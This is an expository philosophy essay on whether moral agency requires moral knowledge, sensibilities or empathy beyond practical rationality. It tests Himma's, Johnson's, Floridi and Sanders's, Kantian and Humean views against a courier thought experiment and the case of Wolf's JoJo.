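# What moral agency requires beyond practical rationality: moral knowledge, moral sensibilities and empathic rationality

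## Moral agents, rational agents and the gap between them

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons, can do wrong, and can appropriately be praised or blamed. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act. For example, the pain of a broken leg is a moral reason not to break someone's leg. Ordinary adults are the standard examples of moral agents, and infants, dogs and thermostats are the usual examples of things that are not.

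Philosophers have long connected moral agency with reason, and in everyday life the two mostly go together, because the people we blame can think about what they are doing. But reasoning well about what to do may be a different ability from grasping that some acts are wrong. Someone could form goals, gather facts, choose effective means and carry out a plan without ever recognizing that hurting a stranger counts against it. Several philosophers hold that such a person would not be a moral agent and that moral agency requires something beyond practical rationality, though they disagree about what. Many of them were writing about machines, which are easy to imagine planning skillfully without anything like a conscience, but their proposals concern what any being would need to be a moral agent.

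### Agents and patients

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, action depends on intention, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. People can still do things they don't intend. If you turn on a light and so alert a burglar you knew nothing about, you intended only to turn on the light, but you also alerted the burglar. Much harm happens this way, as the unintended part of something a person did on purpose.

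Some writers use "agent" more loosely, for any organism or program that pursues a goal, and on the loosest views bacteria qualify. Moral agency requires more. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, compares trees, dogs and people. A tree is not an agent, because growing leaves is not an act, but a dog is an agent because it does act. Only people deliberate on reasons, which makes them rational agents as well.

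A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. Most people think a dog is one, since kicking a dog for fun wrongs it, although the dog cannot wrong anybody. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. That assumption may be false if there can be agents without feelings, as Semler (2025) argues at length in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*.

### Doing wrong, having duties and deserving blame

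The term "moral agent" covers several ideas that usually but not always go together. Semler collects definitions from the literature and finds that Vinit Haksar's combines being accountable, being subject to moral duties and being open to praise and blame, without settling whether a moral agent needs all of these or only some. The discussion below needs to distinguish three ideas.

An agent can do wrong if its acts can be wrong and not merely harmful. A rockfall can kill a climber, but it does not wrong the climber. An agent is subject to moral duties if it is morally required to act in certain ways. An agent is blameworthy for a particular act if other people would be justified in holding that act against it.

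Blameworthiness is the easiest of the three to separate from the other two. A nurse who injects a patient from a bottle that the manufacturer has mislabelled had a duty not to poison the patient and, on many views, did something wrong, but deserves no blame. The nurse is still a moral agent, because a moral agent is a *candidate* for blame, and a candidate can have a good excuse on every occasion.

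Wrongdoing and duty are harder to separate, since a wrong is ordinarily a breach of some duty. Even so, parents tell a two-year-old that biting is wrong well before they think the child has duties. Semler classes toddlers as agents but not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. On that view, the parents are teaching the child a standard that does not yet bind the child.

How demanding any further requirement for moral agency seems depends on how one defines moral agency. Requiring moral knowledge seems excessive if a moral agent is just something whose acts can turn out good or bad for others, but modest if it is something that can deserve blame, because blaming a being that could not have known better seems unfair. Himma takes the second view, holding that to be subject to moral standards is to be accountable under them, and that someone who cannot tell right from wrong is not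 an appropriate target of censure.

### Practical rationality and the efficient planner

Practical rationality is the capacity to decide what to do in light of one's goals and beliefs and to act on that decision. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that such reasoning is practical in two ways, since it is about action and it moves the reasoner to act. People do not always exercise this capacity, and a lapse does not show that they lack it. For example, someone may judge that it is time to get back to a conference paper and then read a mystery novel for another hour. The same will hold for whatever capacities moral agency requires.

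Instrumental rationality is the part of practical rationality that concerns taking suitable means to whatever ends one has. Philosophers have long disputed whether reason can also criticise the ends themselves. Those who think it can will be less ready to accept that a fully rational agent might be blind to morality.

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) explain the standard view by dividing the whole capacity into four smaller ones. The agent can form preferences and goals, hold beliefs and collect facts, weigh these against each other to reach a decision, and carry the decision out.

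A hypothetical courier, the efficient planner, has all four in full measure and nothing else that bears on morality. She wants to deliver a parcel as soon as possible. The short route takes 20 minutes and the long route 30. She knows that on the short route her van will knock down a man who is mending the kerb. She counts his injury as a 5-minute delay, because she will have to stop. The short route would then take 25 minutes, which is still faster than the long one, so she takes it.

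Suppose instead that the police would keep her for 15 minutes. The short route would then take 35 minutes, so she goes the long way round. That day she drives exactly as a considerate person would, and an observer couldn't tell the difference unless the facts changed. Her decision may change if the delay does, but with the same delay she would decide the same way whether the injury was a bruise or a broken spine.

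Semler describes a similar case, in which Aleks must choose between a quick path home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would hurt nobody. A moral agent in this position recognizes that the injury matters morally and counts it as a reason against the quick path. A person can have trouble with either step. Someone might know that causing pain is a reason not to act and yet be poor at reading pain in a face. The planner is excellent at detecting injuries and can predict them to the minute, but she never treats an injury as a moral reason.

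The example needs to specify that the planner *cannot* see the injury as counting against her route, however long she thinks about it. Otherwise she could be like a hired killer, who may treat a victim's death as a scheduling problem while knowing that murder is wrong, and who is clearly a moral agent. Some people will still want to call the planner evil, while others will say she is dangerous in roughly the way a falling tree is.

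### Two lists of conditions

Two accounts have served as poles in the debate over whether machines could be moral agents, and the planner satisfies both.

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), sets out what she takes to be the traditional account. For behaviour to count as action, and so to be fit for moral evaluation, it must meet five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal mental state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states (states that are *about* something), one of which is an intending to act. The planner believes that the short route is quicker, wants the parcel delivered, and intends to drive that way.
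2. There is an outward, bodily event. She turns the wheel.
3. The internal state causes the outward event. She turns the wheel because of what she believes, wants and intends.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world. The van hits the man.
5. The effect falls on a patient, a recipient that can be harmed or helped. The man's leg breaks.

Only the fifth condition refers to anything moral, and it concerns the man rather than the planner. It requires that her act affect somebody who can be harmed, but not that she take any view of the harm.

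Johnson puts most weight on the intending to act, which she traces to the agent's freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary and the same gun within reach, but only John shoots. Their beliefs and desires cannot explain the difference, so she attributes it to John freely forming an intention. She thinks that computers can meet the other four conditions but not the one about mental states, and that even if their internal states counted as mental, they would have no intendings that arise from freedom. Freedom of this sort may well be necessary for moral agency, but it does not fill the gap in the planner's case. The planner can be as free as John and could have chosen the long route, but she sees no moral reason to choose it.

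Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders (2004), by contrast, define agenthood without reference to mental states in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus. An autonomous system can also change its state without a stimulus. (Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean something much more demanding, such as self-government, so "independence" is a safer name for this condition.) An adaptable system can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

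The planner easily passes Floridi and Sanders's test. She changes her plan in response to a traffic report, revises it even when no report has come in, and learns over the months which streets are unreliable and adjusts her time estimates. A routing program could do all of this too, which is the result they want.

They add that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to track. Someone who watches a noughts-and-crosses program over hundreds of games sees it change how it plays. But a person reading all of its code sees fixed instructions that update some stored numbers, and at that level the program does not adapt.

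Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on what the observer tracks. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. Moral agents do not need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can qualify as well as software. If the threshold is that nobody gets hurt, the planner is evil once she takes the short route. But if she lives in a city where the police always detain drivers for 15 minutes and her calculations always favour the long route, she is morally good all her life, although her character and reasoning are the same in both cities. This may be a sensible way to rate couriers or software, but as an account of what makes someone a moral agent, it leaves out what seemed to be missing from the planner. Floridi and Sanders leave this out deliberately, because they want to study what they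 call "mind-less morality".

Johnson wanted to know what separates people from computers, and Floridi and Sanders wanted a notion of moral agent wide enough to include both. They were not asking what separates a moral agent from a merely rational being, so it would be unfair to fault either list for lacking a condition that does this.

### Two kinds of consciousness

Whether the planner lacks consciousness depends on which kind is meant. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the pain of a burn. Access consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished from it in 1995, is the availability of information for reasoning, memory and other mental work. We can at least imagine access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. A philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experience, would pull its hand off a hot stove and feel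 nothing. Semler takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency and argues that phenomenal consciousness is not. The planner has access to the fact of the injury, since she reasons with it. The example leaves open whether she has feelings, but adding some, such as a keen enjoyment of fast driving, would not make her any more of a moral agent.

### Five proposed additions

Behdadi and Munthe grouped together several proposals for what moral agency requires beyond practical rationality, five of which are developed enough to examine separately. Himma requires moral knowledge: the agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic moral rules, and apply them correctly in clear cases. Coleen Macnamara requires moral sensibilities, which are capacities to notice and be moved by what matters morally, including through emotions such as guilt and resentment.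 Steve Torrance requires what he calls empathic rationality, which is practical reasoning informed by a felt grasp of what others experience. Peter Asaro requires the ability to reason ethically, which means deliberating about what one morally ought to do as well as about what will work. For Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, the crucial capacity is moral judgment, the ability to see what one should do in a particular situation when no rule settles it.

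## Does practical rationality already include morality?

Each of the five proposals claims to add a capacity to practical rationality, but whether it does depends on what practical rationality already includes. A follower of Immanuel Kant would deny that the efficient planner reasons perfectly. On this view, she would realize that the man's broken leg counts against her route if she reasoned properly, and she is less rational than she seems if she cannot work this out. David Hume would have said that she reasons correctly but lacks a feeling. Other philosophers start from responsibility and ask whether an agent can recognize reasons and act on them, which leaves open whether any of those reasons must be moral.

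### Hume's instrumental account

The classic case for the instrumental account is in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argues that we use reason to trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to find out what causes what, but that neither kind of reasoning moves anyone to act on its own. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and he would have no use for the total if he didn't care about the debt. Since reasoning alone cannot start an action, Hume infers that it cannot stop one either, and that only another desire can oppose a desire.

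Hume also argues that passions, his word for desires and emotions alike, cannot be false because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent the world as being a certain way. Being angry is in this respect like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. We can call a passion unreasonable only when a false belief comes with it, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist or picks means that will not work. On this view, a man who would let the whole world be destroyed to spare his finger a scratch is not reasoning badly, and neither is someone who prefers a smaller good for himself to a greater one. So for Hume, reason does not require prudence any more than it requires kindness.

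The planner makes no mistake by this standard. If she thought the van would miss the man, someone could correct her, but she knows that it will hit him and roughly how long she will have to stop afterwards.

Hume did not think real people were like her. He counted benevolence and kindness to children among the instincts of human nature, and thought that when such feelings are calm we easily mistake them for reason. In the *Conclusion* to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he finds "some particle of the dove" in everyone, mixed with the wolf and the serpent. So he would agree that morality requires more than reasoning, but he would expect almost everyone to have the feelings it requires.

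The *Conclusion* also contains his hardest case, the sensible knave. The knave notices that honesty is the best policy only as a general rule. Society needs people to respect property, but a single well-chosen theft will not bring society down and may make him a good deal richer. So he follows the rule only when it benefits him. Hume concedes that it will be hard to find an answer that convinces the knave. He replies that honest people have peace of mind and often see knaves give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputations. Even a knave who gets away with it, Hume says, has given up a character he could be content with for "worthless toys and gewgaws". But a knave with enough self-control need not worry about overreaching, and he may not care about peace of mind or that kind of character.

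Unlike the planner, the knave knows what honesty requires, understands why people resent theft, and could presumably leave the money alone. Most of us would readily blame him. If Hume is right about him, someone can reason well and have no sufficient motive to be moral. It doesn't follow that someone can reason well and be *unable to recognize* a moral reason, which the planner example depends on. Much of the philosophical debate about whether it is rational to be moral concerns people like the knave, so its results don't automatically apply to people like the planner.

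The same caution applies to the coherent tyrant. Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, has his facts straight, and has no values that conflict with this aim. Unlike the knave, he has no need to hide. Sharon Street, who holds that a person's reasons follow from that person's own values, accepts that this Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Her theory, metaethical constructivism, still allows people to be wrong about their reasons. A tyrant who also loved his subjects might discover that he had been acting against something he cared about, but Gibbard's Caligula has no such conflict to discover. The theory remains in dispute, and *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) presents five objections to its supposed strengths. But even if Street is right about Caligula's reasons, his coherence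 alone does not settle whether he is a moral agent, because he may know perfectly well that other people call torture wrong and why they do.

### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility depends on how the process behind an action responds to reasons. This involves both receptivity, which is recognizing reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. Receptivity has to show an intelligible pattern. Someone who would see a ticket price of $1,000 as a good reason to skip a concert, but not a price of $2,000, does not understand how prices work as reasons. They require much less reactivity, because weak-willed people, who see what they should do but fail to do it, are still responsible. The same process only has to lead the agent, in some possible situation, to act on a good reason to do otherwise.

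The planner is fully receptive to delays as reasons. She takes the long way round to avoid a 15-minute delay with the police, and would do the same to avoid one of 20 or 30 minutes. If any intelligible pattern of reasons were enough, she would qualify as a moral agent. Fischer and Ravizza avoid this result by requiring that an agent be able to recognize some moral reasons.

R. Jay Wallace builds the same requirement into his account from the start. In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), he holds that a responsible agent must be able to grasp and apply moral reasons and to govern her behaviour by them. He argues that holding people responsible means holding them to moral demands, and that it is unfair to hold someone to a demand she cannot understand or act on. General intelligence does not make such a demand fair, just as being brilliant at accounting does not make it fair to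 criticise someone who cannot hear pitch for singing flat.

T. M. Scanlon disagrees. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that a rational person who places no value on other people's lives can be open to moral criticism even if he cannot see why he should value them. His indifference is itself an attitude toward his victims, and they have reason to object to it. Wallace would not blame the planner, but Scanlon might, depending largely on whether she has *judged* the man's leg unimportant or has never been in a position to judge its importance. Section 1 described her as considering injuries only as delays, so it is hard to attribute to her the judgment that Scanlon's criticism depends on. This favours including moral reasons among those a moral agent must be able to respond to. But if they are included, responsiveness to reasons in general is not enough for moral agency, and Fischer,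 Ravizza and Wallace are themselves requiring something more.

### The Kantian argument

Kant thought that moral requirements bind us whatever we happen to want. He called them categorical imperatives, in contrast to hypothetical imperatives such as "warm the jug if you want your coffee hot". On his view anyone who reasons fully about what to do already has a commitment to obeying them. The best-known recent version of the argument is Christine Korsgaard's, which runs roughly as follows when applied to the planner:

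1. People can step back from their desires. The planner wants to deliver the parcel quickly, and she can ask whether to act on that wish.
2. Once she has stepped back, having the wish does not settle the matter. To act on it, she has to treat it as a reason.
3. What she treats as a reason depends on how she thinks of herself. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself, such as parent, friend or citizen. The planner values herself as a fast courier.
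4. She could stop being a courier, but if she dropped every such identity she would have no reason to do anything. She needs one because she is a reflective being, which is what Korsgaard means by her humanity. So in acting for any reason at all she already values her own humanity.
5. Valuing humanity in herself rationally requires her to value it in other people.
6. The man at the kerb is another person. She is therefore committed to counting his injury as a reason against the short route, whether or not she has noticed this.

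Korsgaard grants that the early steps do not establish morality, since an egoist also has a principle that expresses how he sees himself. The argument therefore depends on steps 4 and 5, and a coherent agent can reject both. In Baker's summary of step 4, we find it unacceptable to have no reason to act or even to live, and Korsgaard takes this as a sign that we value the reflective nature that makes us ask for reasons. But a person can need something without valuing the trait that makes her need it, just as someone who has to eat every few hours may wish that she didn't.

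Step 5 is even more doubtful. The planner could say that her humanity gives *her* reasons and the man's humanity gives *him* reasons. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can have reasons that are in principle only their own. We can understand each other's reasons, but understanding a reason doesn't always give us that reason. A bidder at an auction may understand exactly why her rival wants the painting, and this gives her no reason to let him have it.

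Philippa Foot had already challenged the idea that an amoral person must be irrational. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), she concludes that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She compares morality with etiquette, whose rules also apply to people whatever they want. The rule that a third-person invitation should be answered in the third person, for example, applies even to someone who thinks it is silly. Yet nobody thinks it irrational to ignore etiquette, so Kantians need to explain why morality is different. Foot found no explanation that worked, and suspected that people feel bound by morality because it is taught so strictly to children.

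Foot calls an action irrational when the agent defeats his own purposes. Kantians can fairly object that this definition assumes an instrumental account of rationality, which Foot later gave up. But her challenge to explain how morality differs from etiquette does not depend on that definition. Her example of the villain also separates the question of whether someone is a moral agent from the question of whether he has reason to be moral, which Kantians tend to answer together. A villain is a moral agent if anyone is, so on Foot's view a person can be a moral agent and have no reason to do what morality requires.

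### Smith's argument from agency

Michael Smith has spent thirty years trying to show that moral reasons do not depend on what a person happens to want. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that fully rational people would all end up with the same basic desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he admits that this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's arguments carefully, yet one ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. Smith could not say which of them started from credible premises without already knowing which desires are right.

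Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent, an approach called constitutivism. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard for being good of their kind. A good toaster toasts well, and a good agent knows the world and gets what it wants in it. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, sets out an earlier version of the argument. Suppose an agent wants to believe something whatever the evidence. Satisfying that desire will sometimes stop the agent from knowing the world, so there is a conflict between the two capacities that make it an agent, the capacity to know the world and the capacity to satisfy its desires. The conflict goes away if the agent also has a stronger desire not to interfere with its own thinking. The same reasoning applies to its future thinking. Smith argues that the reasoning also applies to the thinking and choices of other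 agents, because it would be arbitrary for an agent to protect only its own.

In the 2024 version, Smith asks how reliably an ideal agent would do what he has most reason to do. On Hume's picture this takes luck, because other people might want things that get in his way, and then he has to overpower them or live out of their reach. An ideal agent would succeed more reliably if agents as such wanted everyone to have the capacities that agency requires and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith concludes that an agent without these desires is open to rational criticism, and that everyone therefore has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever else they want. The planner has a reason to help a man with a broken leg, since the man will have trouble doing much of what he had planned.

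Davis notes that the move from oneself to others has long been controversial, and it seems to be the weak point in Smith's argument too. My plans are secure because other people don't interfere with me, so a tyrant would be safest if everyone else had the desires Smith describes and he had none of them. Smith answers that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents and treats like cases alike. The tyrant can reply that the cases are not alike, because only one set of plans is his. Smith postpones proving that his conception of the ideal agent is the best one.

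David Enoch raises a more general objection. Knowing what makes a good burglar gives nobody a reason to burgle well, and he asks why knowing what makes a good agent should give anyone a reason to be one. He imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aims that constitutivists build into agency, and asks what it would be missing. Defenders reply that we cannot opt out of agency, since even asking why we should be agents is something an agent does. Even if that is so, being unable to leave a role does not by itself give someone a reason to perform it well, as the case of a conscript who cannot leave the army shows.

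### Committed to morality, but unable to see it

If Hume is right, each of the five proposals adds something to practical rationality, because a being could reason flawlessly and still lack moral knowledge, guilt, empathy and the rest. If moral agency depends on responding to reasons, the proposals are competing accounts of what responding to moral reasons requires.

A Kantian can also accept that moral agents need moral capacities, but will say that these are part of rationality and that the planner as described is impossible. Either the planner could come to see the injury as a reason if she reflected properly, and is a moral agent who reasons badly, or she is incapable of such reflection and is not fully rational. Kantians should therefore expect people with a lasting blindness to moral reasons to have some wider fault in practical reasoning, which is one reason philosophers are interested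 in psychopathy.

The objections to Korsgaard and Smith are serious enough that nobody should rest an account of moral agency on their arguments. But even a successful Kantian argument would leave much about moral agency unexplained. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all the theorems that follow from them, including many she could never prove or even understand. In the same way, the planner could be committed to caring about the man's leg without being able to work out that she is. If blaming her is fair only when she could have seen the reason against the short route, Kantians as well as Humeans have to explain what that ability consists in.

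## Moral knowledge: Himma's conditions

Himma would say that the planner lacks moral knowledge. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) quote his 2009 definition of moral agency in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build machines that behave ethically. On this definition, something is a moral agent if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is an agent.
2. It can make free choices.
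3. It can deliberate about what it ought to do.
4. It can understand moral rules and apply them correctly in "the paradigm cases".

The planner meets conditions 1 and 2 easily. For Himma, an agent is something with intentional states that can lead it to act. To choose freely, it must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you helplessly angry and you lash out, you have not chosen freely.

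Whether she meets condition 3 depends on what "ought" means. She deliberates all day about which road she ought to take, so she meets it if "ought" isn't limited to morality. But if Himma means what one *morally* ought to do, deliberating already requires some moral knowledge, and conditions 3 and 4 overlap.

### The four abilities in condition 4

Himma divides moral knowledge into four abilities. The agent must have a minimally adequate understanding of concepts such as "good", "wrong", "obligatory" and "permissible". It must grasp basic moral principles, such as Himma's example that it is wrong to harm human beings intentionally unless they have done something wrong that would warrant it. It must recognize the facts that make a rule relevant, as when someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger sees that the rule about harm is relevant. And it must apply the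 rules correctly in clear cases, for instance by recognizing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

Noticing the relevant facts is different from applying the rule, though the two are easy to confuse. A hotel guest who packs the bathrobe without wondering whose it is has missed a fact that makes the rule against theft relevant. Another guest may know that the robe belongs to the hotel and that stealing is wrong, but still conclude that taking it isn't stealing. She has noticed the fact but misapplied the rule. Neither guest fails Himma's condition, because bathrobes are not a clear case, but a guest who concluded that taking a stranger's wallet isn't stealing might fail it.

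Having a concept also takes more than using a word correctly. Semler suggests that someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. By the same standard, a child who says that hitting is wrong and sharing is good, but cannot make sense of the question whether sharing could ever be wrong, may have memorised the two sentences without grasping the moral concepts in them.

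### Does Himma require consciousness?

None of Himma's four conditions refers to consciousness, and his readers disagree about whether he requires it. Behdadi and Munthe list him among philosophers who think moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, even if moral responsibility does, but elsewhere in the same article they cite him in connection with an argument that moral agency does require it. Semler thinks he holds that deliberation and understanding both require consciousness, and Tolmeijer and colleagues also take him to require it.

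Himma's own account supports Semler's reading. He grants that the conditions do not mention consciousness explicitly, but thinks it reasonable to hold that all the capacities presuppose it. He also could not easily hold the view that Behdadi and Munthe attribute to him, because he ties moral agency to accountability. If only conscious beings can be accountable, then only conscious beings can be moral agents. This doesn't exclude machines in principle, since he thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and sufficiently like a human being.

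One of his reasons is that praise, censure and punishment make sense only as responses to a being that can feel things like pride and shame. That may be true of punishment, which seems pointless if the wrongdoer cannot mind it. But this reason is about how we treat wrongdoers, and it does not show that *knowing* moral rules requires any feeling.

Semler argues that a being could know its obligations without ever having felt pain. You can know what sandpaper is without having touched any, provided you know that it is rough. In the same way, the being could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do, and Semler thinks this would be enough.

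The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares such a being to a blind person with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She could use colour words correctly most of the time but would not grasp why people find some colours calming, because that depends on how the colours look. He thinks someone without moral emotions would have a similar gap in her grasp of "wrong". Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red, since nobody has a complete grasp of any concept. Semler seems to be right under Himma's condition, which requires only minimal understanding and success in clear cases, such as working out that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to people, which someone can do without ever having been burned.

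### The insanity test

Himma supports the knowledge condition by pointing out that we do not punish people whose psychosis interferes with their ability to understand the moral character of what they do. The best-known legal rule of this kind goes back to 1843, when Daniel M'Naghten killed a civil servant he mistook for the prime minister, Robert Peel. Philosophy Talk's *The Insanity Defense* (2004) summarizes the rule as saying that mentally ill people are not culpable if their illness keeps them from knowing what they are doing or that it is wrong.

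Himma's condition differs from this rule in two ways. The rule applies only when mental illness causes the ignorance, while Himma's condition applies whatever the cause. The rule also concerns one particular act, while Himma's condition concerns a lasting capacity. In this second respect, his condition is closer to older English tests, which asked whether the accused could tell right from wrong in general.

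As Open Casebook's *Insanity* explains, some courts' insanity rules depend on self-control rather than knowledge and may excuse a person who acted on an irresistible impulse. Himma could cover such people under his free choice condition. The casebook also classes insanity as an excuse, which means the act was wrong but the person is not responsible for it. Himma's definition goes further, because a being that lacks the capacity altogether is not subject to moral standards and so cannot do wrong.

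### Four cases

Suppose a man having a psychotic episode pushes a stranger off a railway platform because he is convinced the stranger is about to set off a bomb. The table compares him with a dog, a four-year-old and a competent adult. Himma discusses dogs and psychosis, but the table's detailed entries are one way of applying his conditions.

| | Dog | Four-year-old | Man with the delusion | Competent adult |
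|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes free choices | Yes, in Himma's minimal sense | Yes | Yes, unless the illness compels him | Yes |
| Deliberates about what it ought to do | No | A little | Yes, from false beliefs | Yes |
| Has moral concepts | No | Simple ones | Yes | Yes |
| Grasps basic principles | No | Some, such as not hitting | Yes | Yes |
| Spots the relevant facts | No | In familiar situations | Not where the delusion interferes | Yes, with lapses |
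| Applies rules to clear cases | No | Often | Yes, given what he believes | Yes |

The man on the platform may reason about right and wrong as well as anyone. If the stranger really had been about to set off a bomb, pushing him might have been justified. And if the man had stolen a sandwich on his way to the station, for reasons unrelated to the bomb, he might deserve blame for that. It seems better to say that he is still a moral agent but has an excuse for the push. Someone whose illness left him unable to understand what "wrong" means would be a different case.

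The four-year-old is a harder case for Himma. Most children that age can say that hitting is wrong, and they know that this covers pushing a brother down the stairs. Himma asks only for minimal understanding, basic principles and clear cases, so the child comes close to meeting every condition. Yet few people would hold her accountable as they would an adult. He could reply that she is still too poor at deliberating, or that she is already a moral agent in simple matters. Perhaps, instead, his condition is too weak and a moral agent must also know *why* hitting is wrong.

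### Who decides which cases are clear?

Himma answers that the paradigm cases help fix what a rule means. If someone denied that fresh blood was red, we would wonder whether he knew what "red" meant. Similarly, someone who could not see that the rule against murder covers burning a person to death would not have understood the rule. On this view, nobody needs to draw up an official list of clear cases, because the clear cases are the ones people use to teach the rule.

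This works less well when people know the word "murder" but disagree about what it covers. Himma's own example is setting fire to a person, and in 1553 the authorities in Geneva burned the theologian Michael Servetus to death for heresy. They knew that murder was wrong, but they thought heresy was a wrong that warranted death, and Himma's basic principle makes an exception for people who have done such a wrong.

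If those magistrates failed the test, they were not moral agents, and nobody can blame them for killing Servetus. If they passed it, the paradigm case has to be narrower than setting fire to a person, perhaps setting fire to someone who has done nothing wrong, just to watch him burn. A narrower case is easier to agree on, but it makes the condition easier to meet. It still seems better, because being terribly wrong about who deserves to suffer is a *moral* mistake, and only moral agents can make moral mistakes.

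Grasping a principle should mean being able to understand and use it, whether or not one believes it. Otherwise, even a narrow test might take sides between moral theories. *Commentary on "Sanity and Irresponsibility"* notes this problem for a similar test of sanity, where even a very general requirement can fit both utilitarianism and Kant's theory but conflict with ethical egoism, the view that an act is right or wrong depending on whether it serves the agent's own interests. A committed ethical egoist would reject Himma's principle about harm, but she could explain it and say which acts it forbids, and she is surely a moral agent.

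### JoJo, the tyrant's son

Susan Wolf's best-known example makes this harder to apply. *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) describes JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, Jo the First. JoJo spends his childhood watching his father at work and comes to share his values. As an adult he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes without reservation.

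Wolf criticized the view that people are responsible for an act if it comes from their will and their will comes from their deepest self. JoJo meets this standard, but Wolf finds it "dubious at best" that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with a childhood like his could have turned out differently. She concludes that the deep self must also be sane. Borrowing from the M'Naghten rule, she takes sanity to include the ability to know right from wrong, which she thinks JoJo lacks.

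JoJo has moral concepts of a sort, since he approves of what he does, and he sees that his victims are suffering. But he cannot use the Geneva magistrates' defence, because he tortures on a whim and can point to no wrong that would justify the torture. So he does not apply the rule about harm correctly even in the clearest cases.

Himma's condition, however, concerns what an agent *can* do, and JoJo may be able to learn. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) argue against Wolf that JoJo's not knowing that torture is wrong does not mean he is unable to know it. They also distinguish his ignorance from the ordinary kind. Most of us know that it is wrong to treat people with ill will, and go wrong when we fail to realize that a particular remark will come across that way. JoJo intends to harm his victims and does not know that this is wrong.

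Faraci and Shoemaker also tested whether people share Wolf's intuition. Students at Bowling Green State University read one of three stories, 30 per story, and rated how blameworthy JoJo was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average was 5.8 when the story described JoJo as a cruel dictator without mentioning his childhood, and 4.77 when it said he grew up with his father in a country cut off from the outside world. In the third story, JoJo had the same upbringing but spent a year abroad at 21, where he saw leaders who cared about their people. The average for that story was 4.93, which was not significantly different from either of the others.

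The upbringing reduced the blame but came nowhere near removing it, and everyone who read the second story thought JoJo deserved some. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that the students blamed him less because learning better would have been hard for him, and still blamed him because they thought he should have managed it. The samples were small, and the stories leave open whether JoJo could have learned, so the ratings don't show whether he has the capacity that Himma requires. If a patient friend could bring him to see that torturing people is wrong, he is a moral agent with a terrible upbringing and perhaps a partial excuse, but if nothing could, he is much more like the planner.

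The difference between not knowing and being unable to know matters for real people as well as imaginary dictators. Wolf suggests that Nazis and slaveholders were not fully responsible either, because their societies gave them mistaken values that they could not help having. But some of them came to know better. John Newton captained slave ships and later campaigned against the slave trade. His example is a reason not to infer that a man was unable to see anything wrong with his values just because he or his neighbours held them, though it doesn't prove that every slave trader could have changed his mind.

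### Knowing the rules without caring

JoJo is committed to his values but mistaken about what is right. Another agent could have correct moral beliefs but no commitment to them. Suppose the planner takes a course on morality and learns the rules as she might learn those of a sport she never intends to play. She can now say that it is wrong to break a man's leg to save 5 minutes, and she can name the rule and the facts that make it relevant, but she still takes the short route.

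If condition 3 covers any practical deliberation, she now meets all of Himma's conditions, because none of them mentions motivation. This result has some appeal, since she can no longer plead that she had no way of knowing better, and most of us blame Hume's sensible knave, who knows that theft is wrong and steals anyway. Semler suggests that psychopaths may similarly understand moral concepts and apply them correctly, but choose not to act on them or lack the motivation to do so. They would then be moral agents, though bad ones. Whether real psychopaths fit this description depends on what the experiments show.

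But the course may have taught the planner only what *other people* call wrong. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids, and may apply the rules more reliably than the community's own teenagers do, without seeing any reason to avoid those foods. If the planner knows morality only in this way, her new knowledge does not and could not play a part in her decisions. The knave is probably different in that he could treat the wrongness of theft as a reason not to steal, but doesn't.

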